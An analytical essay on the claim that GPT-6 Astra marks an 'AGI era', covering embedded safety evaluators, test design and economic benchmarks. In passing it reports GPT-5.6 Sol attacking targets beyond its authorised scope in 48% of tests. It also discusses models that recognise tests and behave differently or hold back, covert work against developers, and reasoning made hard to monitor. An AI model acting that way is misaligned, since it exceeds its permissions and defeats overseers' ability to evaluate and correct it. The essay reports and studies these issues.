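In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Anthropic started with METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

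Altman's promise went further than the agreements do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee.

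METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs. Anthropic does pay another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, which also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Such funding surely would be better, because an evaluator has a reason not to upset a client that pays it.

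OpenAI has agreed a topic with each group. Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and Transluce will examine how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, where a model learns by trial and error, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

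These are important safety questions, but none of the four groups is responsible for checking whether OpenAI has reached AGI or how much AI is speeding up its research. Nobody embedded at OpenAI is in a position to confirm or refute the claim about "the AGI era". METR did examine how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

Anthropic can require METR to remove non-public information, but METR can disclose that it did so and whether this affected the conclusions. Apollo has a similar right to disclose redactions made for OpenAI, which may not ask for one merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly.

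Transluce accepted a tighter restriction. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. They may help the board, but the public can't use them to judge whether an insider's excitement about an unreleased model is justified.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but it would be much harder to defend for a finding that a model is less capable than the company said.

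**Evaluators sometimes publish bad news.** METR (2026) published its complaints about Anthropic's risk report in May and publicly disagreed with the company again in November. It therefore deserves more trust than an evaluator that had published only agreement.

METR has also been candid about the pressure on it. Before approving the release of its information, any company in the spring pilot could withdraw without the public knowing. Four companies took part, but readers can't rule out that a fifth joined and left. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced its decisions. However, unlike some earlier agreements, the pilot's agreements did not give companies the right to approve the public report.

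Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, avoid part of this problem because taxpayers fund them. But they too have mostly relied on companies to give them access voluntarily, so a company that disliked an institute's findings could cooperate less.

### A rating that held up

OpenAI's "critical" cybersecurity rating for Astra is an insider claim that outsiders later supported. OpenAI judged its own model against its own threshold, though experts from other organisations also assessed the model.

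On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported results from its hardest simulated company network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and planted no way in. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, so the test could separate a very capable model from a slightly less capable one. The institute said the result supported the rating for both models.

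The task was easier than a real attack because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. The institute may also have a mild interest in finding dangerous AI, since its job is to study it. But it doesn't sell OpenAI's products, and the rating was specific enough for a test to contradict it. If Astra had failed every time, as Sol did, OpenAI's judgement would have looked doubtful.

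### Weber's cylinders

Such a test settles an argument only if both sides agree that the test was good. In 1969 Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, reported that he had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. His detectors were aluminium cylinders weighing more than a tonne. A passing wave should make them vibrate very slightly, but so do heat and traffic. Weber therefore installed one cylinder in Maryland and another about 1,000 kilometres away near Chicago, and looked for vibrations that occurred in both at once. He found more of these than he expected by chance.

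By the mid-1970s several other groups had built detectors and found nothing. Weber could reply that none of them had copied his equipment exactly. The sociologist Harry Collins, who interviewed many of the physicists, thought this argument was circular and called the problem the experimenter's regress. A good detector finds gravitational waves if there are any strong enough to find, but the physicists had built the detectors to discover whether there were any. They couldn't tell whether a detector that found nothing was working properly until they knew whether there were waves to find, and they needed a working detector to learn that.

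The regress doesn't arise in a school laboratory, because the teacher knows what the experiment should show. When a phenomenon is new, nobody knows this, so the dispute shifts from the result to whether the test was sound. Weber's critics tried to escape the regress by giving the cylinders small electrical pushes of known strength. Their signal processing detected these pushes better than Weber's did. Weber replied that real waves might have a different shape from the pushes.

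In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins argued that experiments alone could not end such a dispute, and that scientists had to negotiate what would count as a competent experiment. Allan Franklin, a physicist who writes on the philosophy of experiment, replied that the physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's results. One of Weber's computer programs had an error that produced false coincidences. He also reported coincidences between his detector and another group's, but the two records turned out to use different time zones, so the vibrations he had matched were about four hours apart.

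Franklin has the stronger argument. A method is faulty if it finds an effect where there can't be one, and people can see that without knowing what a perfect gravitational-wave detector looks like. Robert Wood showed the same thing when he removed the prism from an N-ray experiment and the observer still reported the rays in the same places. This kind of check can only expose a bad test, though, and Collins was right that it doesn't tell anyone which test to trust.

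### Agreeing on the test beforehand

The regress applies to AGI in nearly the same form. A good test of AGI is one that a system passes if and only if it is AGI, but people disagree about which systems are AGI. Supporters can therefore blame the test when a model fails, and doubters can say the test measured something else when a model passes. In the dispute over ARC Prize's harness, for example, OpenAI said the official setup handicapped its model, while ARC Prize said fair comparisons required a common setup. Sol's score couldn't show which was right. The panel that was to verify any declaration of AGI under OpenAI's 2025 contract with Microsoft would have faced the same problem.

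One answer is for the two sides to agree on a test before either knows the result. Gravitational-wave physicists did something similar in September 2010, when a few members of the LIGO collaboration secretly added an artificial signal to the data from its detectors. Their colleagues, who had agreed in advance that this might happen, found the signal, spent months analysing it and drafted a paper. They learned only in March 2011 that it was fake. When a real wave arrived in 2015, the collaboration already had evidence that its methods could recognise one.

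People can decide in advance what would change their minds, even though nobody can secretly insert a fake AGI into a test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims first and that evaluators then try to verify or falsify them. The same procedure would work for capability claims. The two sides could agree on the kind of task, the harness, the number of attempts and the passing score, while an outside group kept the specific tasks secret, as the organisers of CASP did for protein structures. They could also run an older model that nobody considers AGI. If it passed, they would know that the test was too easy.

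ARC Prize offers a small example of how this can help. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, it expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games the AI solved. Astra needed fewer, and ARC Prize acknowledged that its hypothesis had been wrong. It could learn from the result without accepting that Astra was AGI.

Agreeing on a test in advance avoids a circular argument only among those who take part. A philosopher who thinks AGI requires consciousness won't be persuaded by a score on any set of games. A company can also choose a test that it already knows its system will pass. Still, a public commitment makes it embarrassing for either side to dismiss the test after seeing the result.

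### When the model notices the test

Unlike Weber's cylinders, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which is a problem even for an agreed test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, which found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects what they do.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it had permission to do. Sol attacked something outside its authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra in none. Astra may really behave better, but if it detected that it was being tested, this result is much weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Evaluators may find it harder to check for this in Astra than in Sol, because OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor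 in tests that explicitly asked it to evade monitoring.

Tests of ability are less affected when a model recognises that it is being tested. A model can behave well because someone is watching, but it can't solve an unfamiliar hidden game without the ability to solve it, unless it cheats. A high score on a secure test is therefore still good evidence, though a low score is harder to interpret because the model might have held back. Recognising the test is thus more likely to hide a true claim that the model has reached some level of ability than to support a false one.

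Evaluators can partly avoid the problem by studying how models behave outside tests. Apollo will look at how OpenAI's models behave when the company uses them internally, and METR will have records from the training run it is examining. This work requires inside access and the company's permission.

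## Which criteria follow, and how does the "AGI era" claim fare against them?

Most people will never get a company's permission to study its models from the inside. They can still ask some simple questions about a claim, and the cases so far suggest eight:

1. Did anyone define the threshold beforehand? Someone who chooses the definition after seeing the result can choose one that fits.
2. What would count against the claim? A claim that fits every possible result gains no support from any of them.
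3. Does the effect grow with better measurement? Real effects tend to become clearer as tests improve, and mistakes tend to shrink.
4. Was the judge blind or independent? Honest people often see what they expect to see, as Barnes did when he counted flashes.
5. What does the speaker gain? A speaker with a lot to gain is more likely to make the claim when it is false.
6. Can critics get access? A visitor may find within hours an error that all the insiders share.
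7. Did the claim survive follow-up? The first confirmations often copy the original mistake, so later ones matter more.
8. Do outside indicators move as the claim predicts? A real change usually has side effects that the claimants don't control.

### A trial on four old claims

The table gives the answers a well-informed outsider could have given at the time: shortly before Robert Wood's visit for N-rays, after the first few weeks for cold fusion, after the second run for OPERA's fast neutrinos, and, for the Wright brothers, when Scientific American reported on their witnesses.

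| | N-rays, mid-1904 | Cold fusion, May 1989 | OPERA, late 2011 | Wrights, April 1906 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold defined? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could anything count against it? | No | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Grows with better measurement? | No | No | Unchanged | Yes |
| Blind or independent judge? | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Speaker's gain | Fame | Patents | Fame | A government contract |
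| Access for critics? | Yes | Little | Partly | No |
| Survived follow-up? | Mostly not | Mostly not | Yes | Yes |
| Outside indicators agree? | None known | No | No | No |

The Wrights fail the access criterion. They also had a contract to win, and the newspapers that should have noticed their flights had printed almost nothing. OPERA's physicists had less to gain and were much more open, and their result had just held up when the experiment was repeated. Anyone who only counted good answers would have rated the two claims about equally, although the Wrights really had flown and a loose cable had caused OPERA's result.

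The Wrights deserved more belief because 11 of the 17 witnesses they named answered the magazine's letter and described something anyone can recognise. That evidence would have been very unlikely if the flights had never happened. OPERA's repeat used the same clock as the original, so it would have matched the original result whether or not the clock was wrong. The questions are therefore useful for finding the one or two strongest pieces of evidence, but adding up the answers is a mistake.

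Access is also a poor sign of whether a claim is true, and mostly affects how soon people find out. Blondlot let Wood into his laboratory, for example, but N-rays didn't exist.

These eight questions come partly from the same four cases that the table tests them on, so they look better than they are. A yes-or-no question answered by coin toss has a one in sixteen chance of sorting all four cases correctly, so about three out of fifty such questions would be expected to work perfectly by luck. A fair test would apply the eight questions to claims that nobody can judge yet, record the answers now, and compare them with the outcome in a few years.

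### What Brockman said on 3 September

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios, OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, in its largest training run so far. For the first time, other AI models played a significant part in supervising the training.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that a particularly important new ability was computer use, meaning operating ordinary software through the screen as a person does. In a demonstration video, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. Another video showed a person giving the computer spoken instructions. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) described that video as seamless, "albeit staged".

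Brockman then said he thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". In Information Age's version, he guessed that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time, and I think it might be about this model". Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) quotes his most direct statement, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

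He hedged these remarks. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler, left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, and made no formal declaration for the company. Forlini reports that he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment and now thought it had come in bits and pieces.

Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* drops some of Brockman's hedges. It has him predicting that people will see that "it's about this time and it's about this model", without the "might". Its summary says that OpenAI considers Astra the arrival of AGI, which Brockman had avoided saying. A reader would reasonably mistake his personal guess for a company announcement.

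Five months earlier, Brockman had been less sure. Around the start of April, Kantrowitz asked him in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* whether he agreed with Jensen Huang that AGI had arrived, and Brockman put OpenAI at 70 to 80% of the way. He admitted that his answer was more of a "vibe" than science, but he gave his own standard. He said AGI would still be uneven, but even at its weakest it would manage almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. He expected this within the next couple of years.

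That is the most useful thing Brockman has said on the subject, because it is specific enough to be proved wrong. In September he could have said that Astra met the April standard and given his evidence. The launch coverage mentions no test of Astra against that standard.

Huang, whose company supplies OpenAI, wrote the following Monday that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. At about the same time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, as Information Age reports. His view differed from that of OpenAI's president, who thought the company had reached AGI.

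### How experts replied

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He said he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is a good reply because people can check it. However, Brockman had said in April that he expected AGI to be uneven, so a few such failures wouldn't refute his claim.

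Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney also doubted that Astra was AGI, arguing that nobody has a stable enough definition to measure it against. She called this "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". She is right that a high score on one test can't show that a system belongs to a new category of intelligence. But without a good enough definition, nobody can show that Astra isn't AGI either, so her argument is a better reason to leave the question open than to answer no.

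Musser interviewed two longtime AGI researchers. Ben Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it was faster than him but did nothing he couldn't do himself. That counts against calling it superintelligent, but not against calling it AGI, because a machine exactly as capable as Goertzel would fit the same description. His other complaint, that it lacks a creative spark, is more relevant. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason much better than a person despite having read far less, but people don't meet that standard either.

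ARC Prize, whose benchmark supplied the most impressive number of the launch, said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

### Two claims in one

Brockman was making two claims. The first, that Astra is a big advance, does well on the criteria. Paying customers could try the model within days. ARC Prize tested it independently on hidden games, and three months later the UK AI Security Institute found that it could break into a hardened network. OpenAI had a great deal to gain from the claim, but the outside tests matter more than its motives.

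The other claim, that this advance amounts to AGI, fails on the first two questions. Brockman gave no definition in September, and he named no result that would change his mind. That makes the remaining questions hard to apply, because even critics with full access to Astra wouldn't know what to look for.

Calling it an "era" makes this worse. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) treats Brockman's statement as a historical claim. The first smartphone lacked many features of later ones and still began the smartphone era, so Astra might begin an AGI era without being AGI. That is a reasonable way to talk about history, but as Bauschard says, such a claim is harder to falsify, and it lets the speaker use the word AGI without showing that any system qualifies.

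It is also unclear why the era should begin with this model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) notes that Nvidia had scored 100% on the ARC benchmark by adding memory software and tools to Claude Opus 5, an existing Anthropic model. On DeepSWE, a test of AI coding agents, Astra scored 74.1% and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 72.7%, so any argument that Astra is AGI because of its software engineering applies almost as well to Sol.

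Brockman also mentioned that the US government had examined Astra and asked for no changes, but the government wasn't deciding whether Astra was AGI. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), companies take part in such reviews voluntarily, and the government had no power to block the release.

### Most economically valuable work

Under OpenAI's charter, AGI must outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the exact wording matters. Forlini gives OpenAI's standard as "all" valuable work, which is far harder to meet than "most". Outperforming humans is also harder than equaling them. If physical work counts, the definition is very hard to meet for a model that works through a computer. Suppose, for illustration, that computer work makes up 60% of all work by value. An AI limited to computer work would have to outperform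 people at more than five sixths of it to exceed half of the total.

OpenAI has its own test of economically valuable work, GDPval, but TechRepublic points out that the launch materials left it out. Because OpenAI could have run the test and published the score, the omission is weak evidence that the score was disappointing. It is only weak evidence because older models may already have done so well on GDPval that the test no longer distinguished them from new ones.

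METR's November results are the best evidence for the claim. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the number of hours the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

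Few people could finish a 27-hour programming task in an afternoon, so this looks a lot like outperforming humans. But a contractor who failed at half of such jobs would soon lose clients. Most paid work also has no answer key, and the models did badly on METR's own task of that kind, which was to design a useful evaluation.

The launch evidence for computer use comes from OpenAI. According to Fast Company Middle East, the company reported that Astra completed more desktop tasks correctly than Sol, an older model, in about half the time. This comparison does not show whether Astra outperforms an office worker.

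Several outside groups have tested AI on work that people are paid to do. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects worth an average of $600 each. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best system scored 2.5% when the index came out. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

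Fable 5 is older than Astra, and 15.8% is about 38 of the 240 projects, far short of most. But the score doubled about every three months, and at that pace it would pass 50% within another five months. Progress may well slow, since the easiest projects presumably come first, but a sceptic who relies on the low score should check it again soon.

Scores are much higher on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of investment banking, corporate law and management consulting tasks that take several hours. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% and Opus 5.5 at 73.5%. Mercor recruits professionals to help train and test AI, so it has an interest in the field's success, but the gap between 15.8% and 75.5% probably has more to do with the different tasks and newer models than with that interest. Someone could argue either that AI can do "most" work or that it can't, depending on which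 benchmark they chose.

Even very high scores wouldn't settle the matter, because an AI could do well on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index and still be unable to take over a digital profession from start to finish. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review of the three benchmarks for Epoch AI, the group behind FrontierMath, found that their tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Real jobs also require people to work out what needs doing, find the right information and deal with colleagues who change their minds.

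Epoch has tried to close this gap by testing models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the scoring criteria on average. That doesn't mean they finished 65% of the tasks. A model could get about the same score by doing two tasks in three perfectly, in which case it could take over a lot of work, or by doing two thirds of what every report needs, in which case it would produce no usable reports.

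The next round of tests helps to distinguish these possibilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November tests of six models, including Astra's successor, none of which met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. This is the most direct evidence against the claim. It comes from a single small organisation, whose staff may be reluctant to conclude that they are replaceable, and Epoch's researchers are surely better at their jobs than the average office worker. But even Astra's successor fell short, after two more months of development.

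These results also bear on Brockman's April standard, because Epoch's tasks are intellectual work done on a computer. If AI could do almost any such task, at least one of the six models should have passed. Brockman could fairly answer that most people would also fail Epoch's tasks.

Employment data are a slower test. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found in November that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and took more hours. Clients who could get better work from an AI alone would have little reason to pay freelancers for longer projects. But both companies benefit from the message that AI creates work for people.

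Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but reported no widespread displacement. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and noted that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

None of this looks like an economy in which machines outperform people at most work. It doesn't quite refute the claim, because the charter defines AGI by what systems can do, and employers may take years to use them. A lack of effect on jobs is much stronger evidence against the arrival of transformative AI than against the arrival of AGI.

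Overall, the evidence suggests that Astra didn't meet the charter's definition in September 2026. It probably came closest in programming and well-specified office tasks. Its scores tended to be lower on tests that were closer to ordinary jobs, which is a bad sign on the third criterion, though all of these scores have been rising quickly.

### The best case that AGI is here

The most thorough academic argument appeared as a comment in Nature in February 2026, seven months before Astra. It was written by four researchers at the University of California San Diego, none of whom was announcing a product: the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy.

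They argue that people demand more of machines than of each other. In the university's account of the comment, Erika Johnson explains that by general intelligence they mean breadth across many domains and real depth within them. It doesn't require perfection, since experts make mistakes, or mastery of everything, since no one has that. It also doesn't require a human-like mind or a body. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

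Chen and colleagues then note that people recognise intelligence in each other by watching what they do. They describe three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second includes gold-medal results in mathematical olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. They concluded that the best models had reached the first two levels. Since a person with the same record would easily count as generally intelligent, they saw no good reason to deny that a machine does.

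Their case has become stronger since then, because AI has disproved a famous conjecture of Erdős and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it has at least started on the third level. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, agreed with them even before those results. Duraisamy concedes a lot by adding "jagged" and "operational", but human abilities are uneven too.

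Even if this argument is right, it doesn't support Brockman's date. Chen and colleagues were describing models released before February 2026, and two months after that, Brockman said OpenAI was only 70 to 80% of the way there.

### The best case that it isn't

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in Nature and published a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the original meaning of AGI, which was flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. They point out that companies train models on material resembling the benchmarks, so a model can score well and then fail on a slightly different problem.

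They also cite an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two often gave the same verdicts, but when evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, whereas the models tended to answer confidently. A manager would care about that difference, because an employee who doesn't know when to be unsure needs constant checking.

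Some of their evidence is now out of date. They wrote that AI's successes with Erdős problems came mainly from searching and recombining known techniques, and that models struggle with long tasks. The unit distance result and METR's 27-hour time horizon make both points much harder to defend. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise overall productivity by no more than 0.66% in ten years, but he made that forecast before the current models existed.

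The philosopher Tim Maudlin raises a different objection in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He imagines an enormous table that lists a good reply to every possible typed input. A machine that looked up its replies in the table would pass any written test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. So intelligence can't just be a matter of behaviour, and it is reasonable to consider how a system was built. Maudlin is right about the table, but he then treats language models as real examples of unintelligent systems that give mostly good answers, when whether they are unintelligent is still in dispute.

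Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and colleagues start from a human-centred definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later dismiss tasks that need a body as a human-centred bias. This is a fair criticism, though they could answer it by limiting the definition to tasks that don't involve movement.

A better case against AGI in late 2026 would start with Epoch's tests and rely less on old failures or the nature of intelligence. In those tests, the best available models still fell short of an ordinary employee's standard on ordinary work. A model's parameters also don't change as it works, so it has to rely on notes where a new employee would learn the job. Astra's score on the ARC games fell by more than a third when it had to select what to record in its notes. A person who needed that much help to remember what they had learned would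 struggle in most jobs, however good they were at mathematics.

### Facts and words

With the same evidence, the answer depends on what AGI has to be able to do:

| What AGI requires | Does Astra qualify? |
| --- | --- |
| Handling open-ended tasks that nobody trained it for | Yes, and so did models from 2023 |
| Breadth and depth comparable to one person's | Probably yes |
| Almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer | Probably not |
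| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Probably not |
| Equalling the median person in every mental faculty | Not shown, and one serious weakness would be enough to fail |
| Inventing new concepts and research programmes | Not shown |

Google DeepMind researchers have tried to avoid a yes-or-no answer by defining levels of AGI. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that their scheme distinguishes "emerging" AGI from "competent", "expert" and superintelligent AI by how a system compares with people across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The 2025 update of their paper rated that year's models "emerging". People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived might well agree on the level.

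The last row of the table sets a very high bar. Bauschard cites a thought experiment by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, in which researchers train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it can come up with general relativity. Success would be a wonderful demonstration, but it is a strange requirement for human-level intelligence, since almost every person who has ever lived would fail the test.

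One way to tell a dispute about facts from a dispute about words is to ask whether the two sides expect different results from some test. Maudlin and Chen could agree about every answer Astra will ever give and still disagree about whether it is intelligent, so no experiment on its behaviour would settle their disagreement. An employer deciding whether to use the model doesn't need to know who is right. Much of the argument between Chen's group and Marcus's is also about how to define AGI.

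Other disagreements are factual, and some will be settled fairly soon. Walsh expects failures that an eight-year-old would avoid, and anyone with a subscription can look for them. Epoch can repeat its tests on each new model. It will become clear whether freelance clients keep paying people for the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Brockman also predicted that in a couple of years people will say AGI was created at about the time of Astra's release. That should be possible to check by late 2028, although people could say it just because OpenAI had popularised the phrase.
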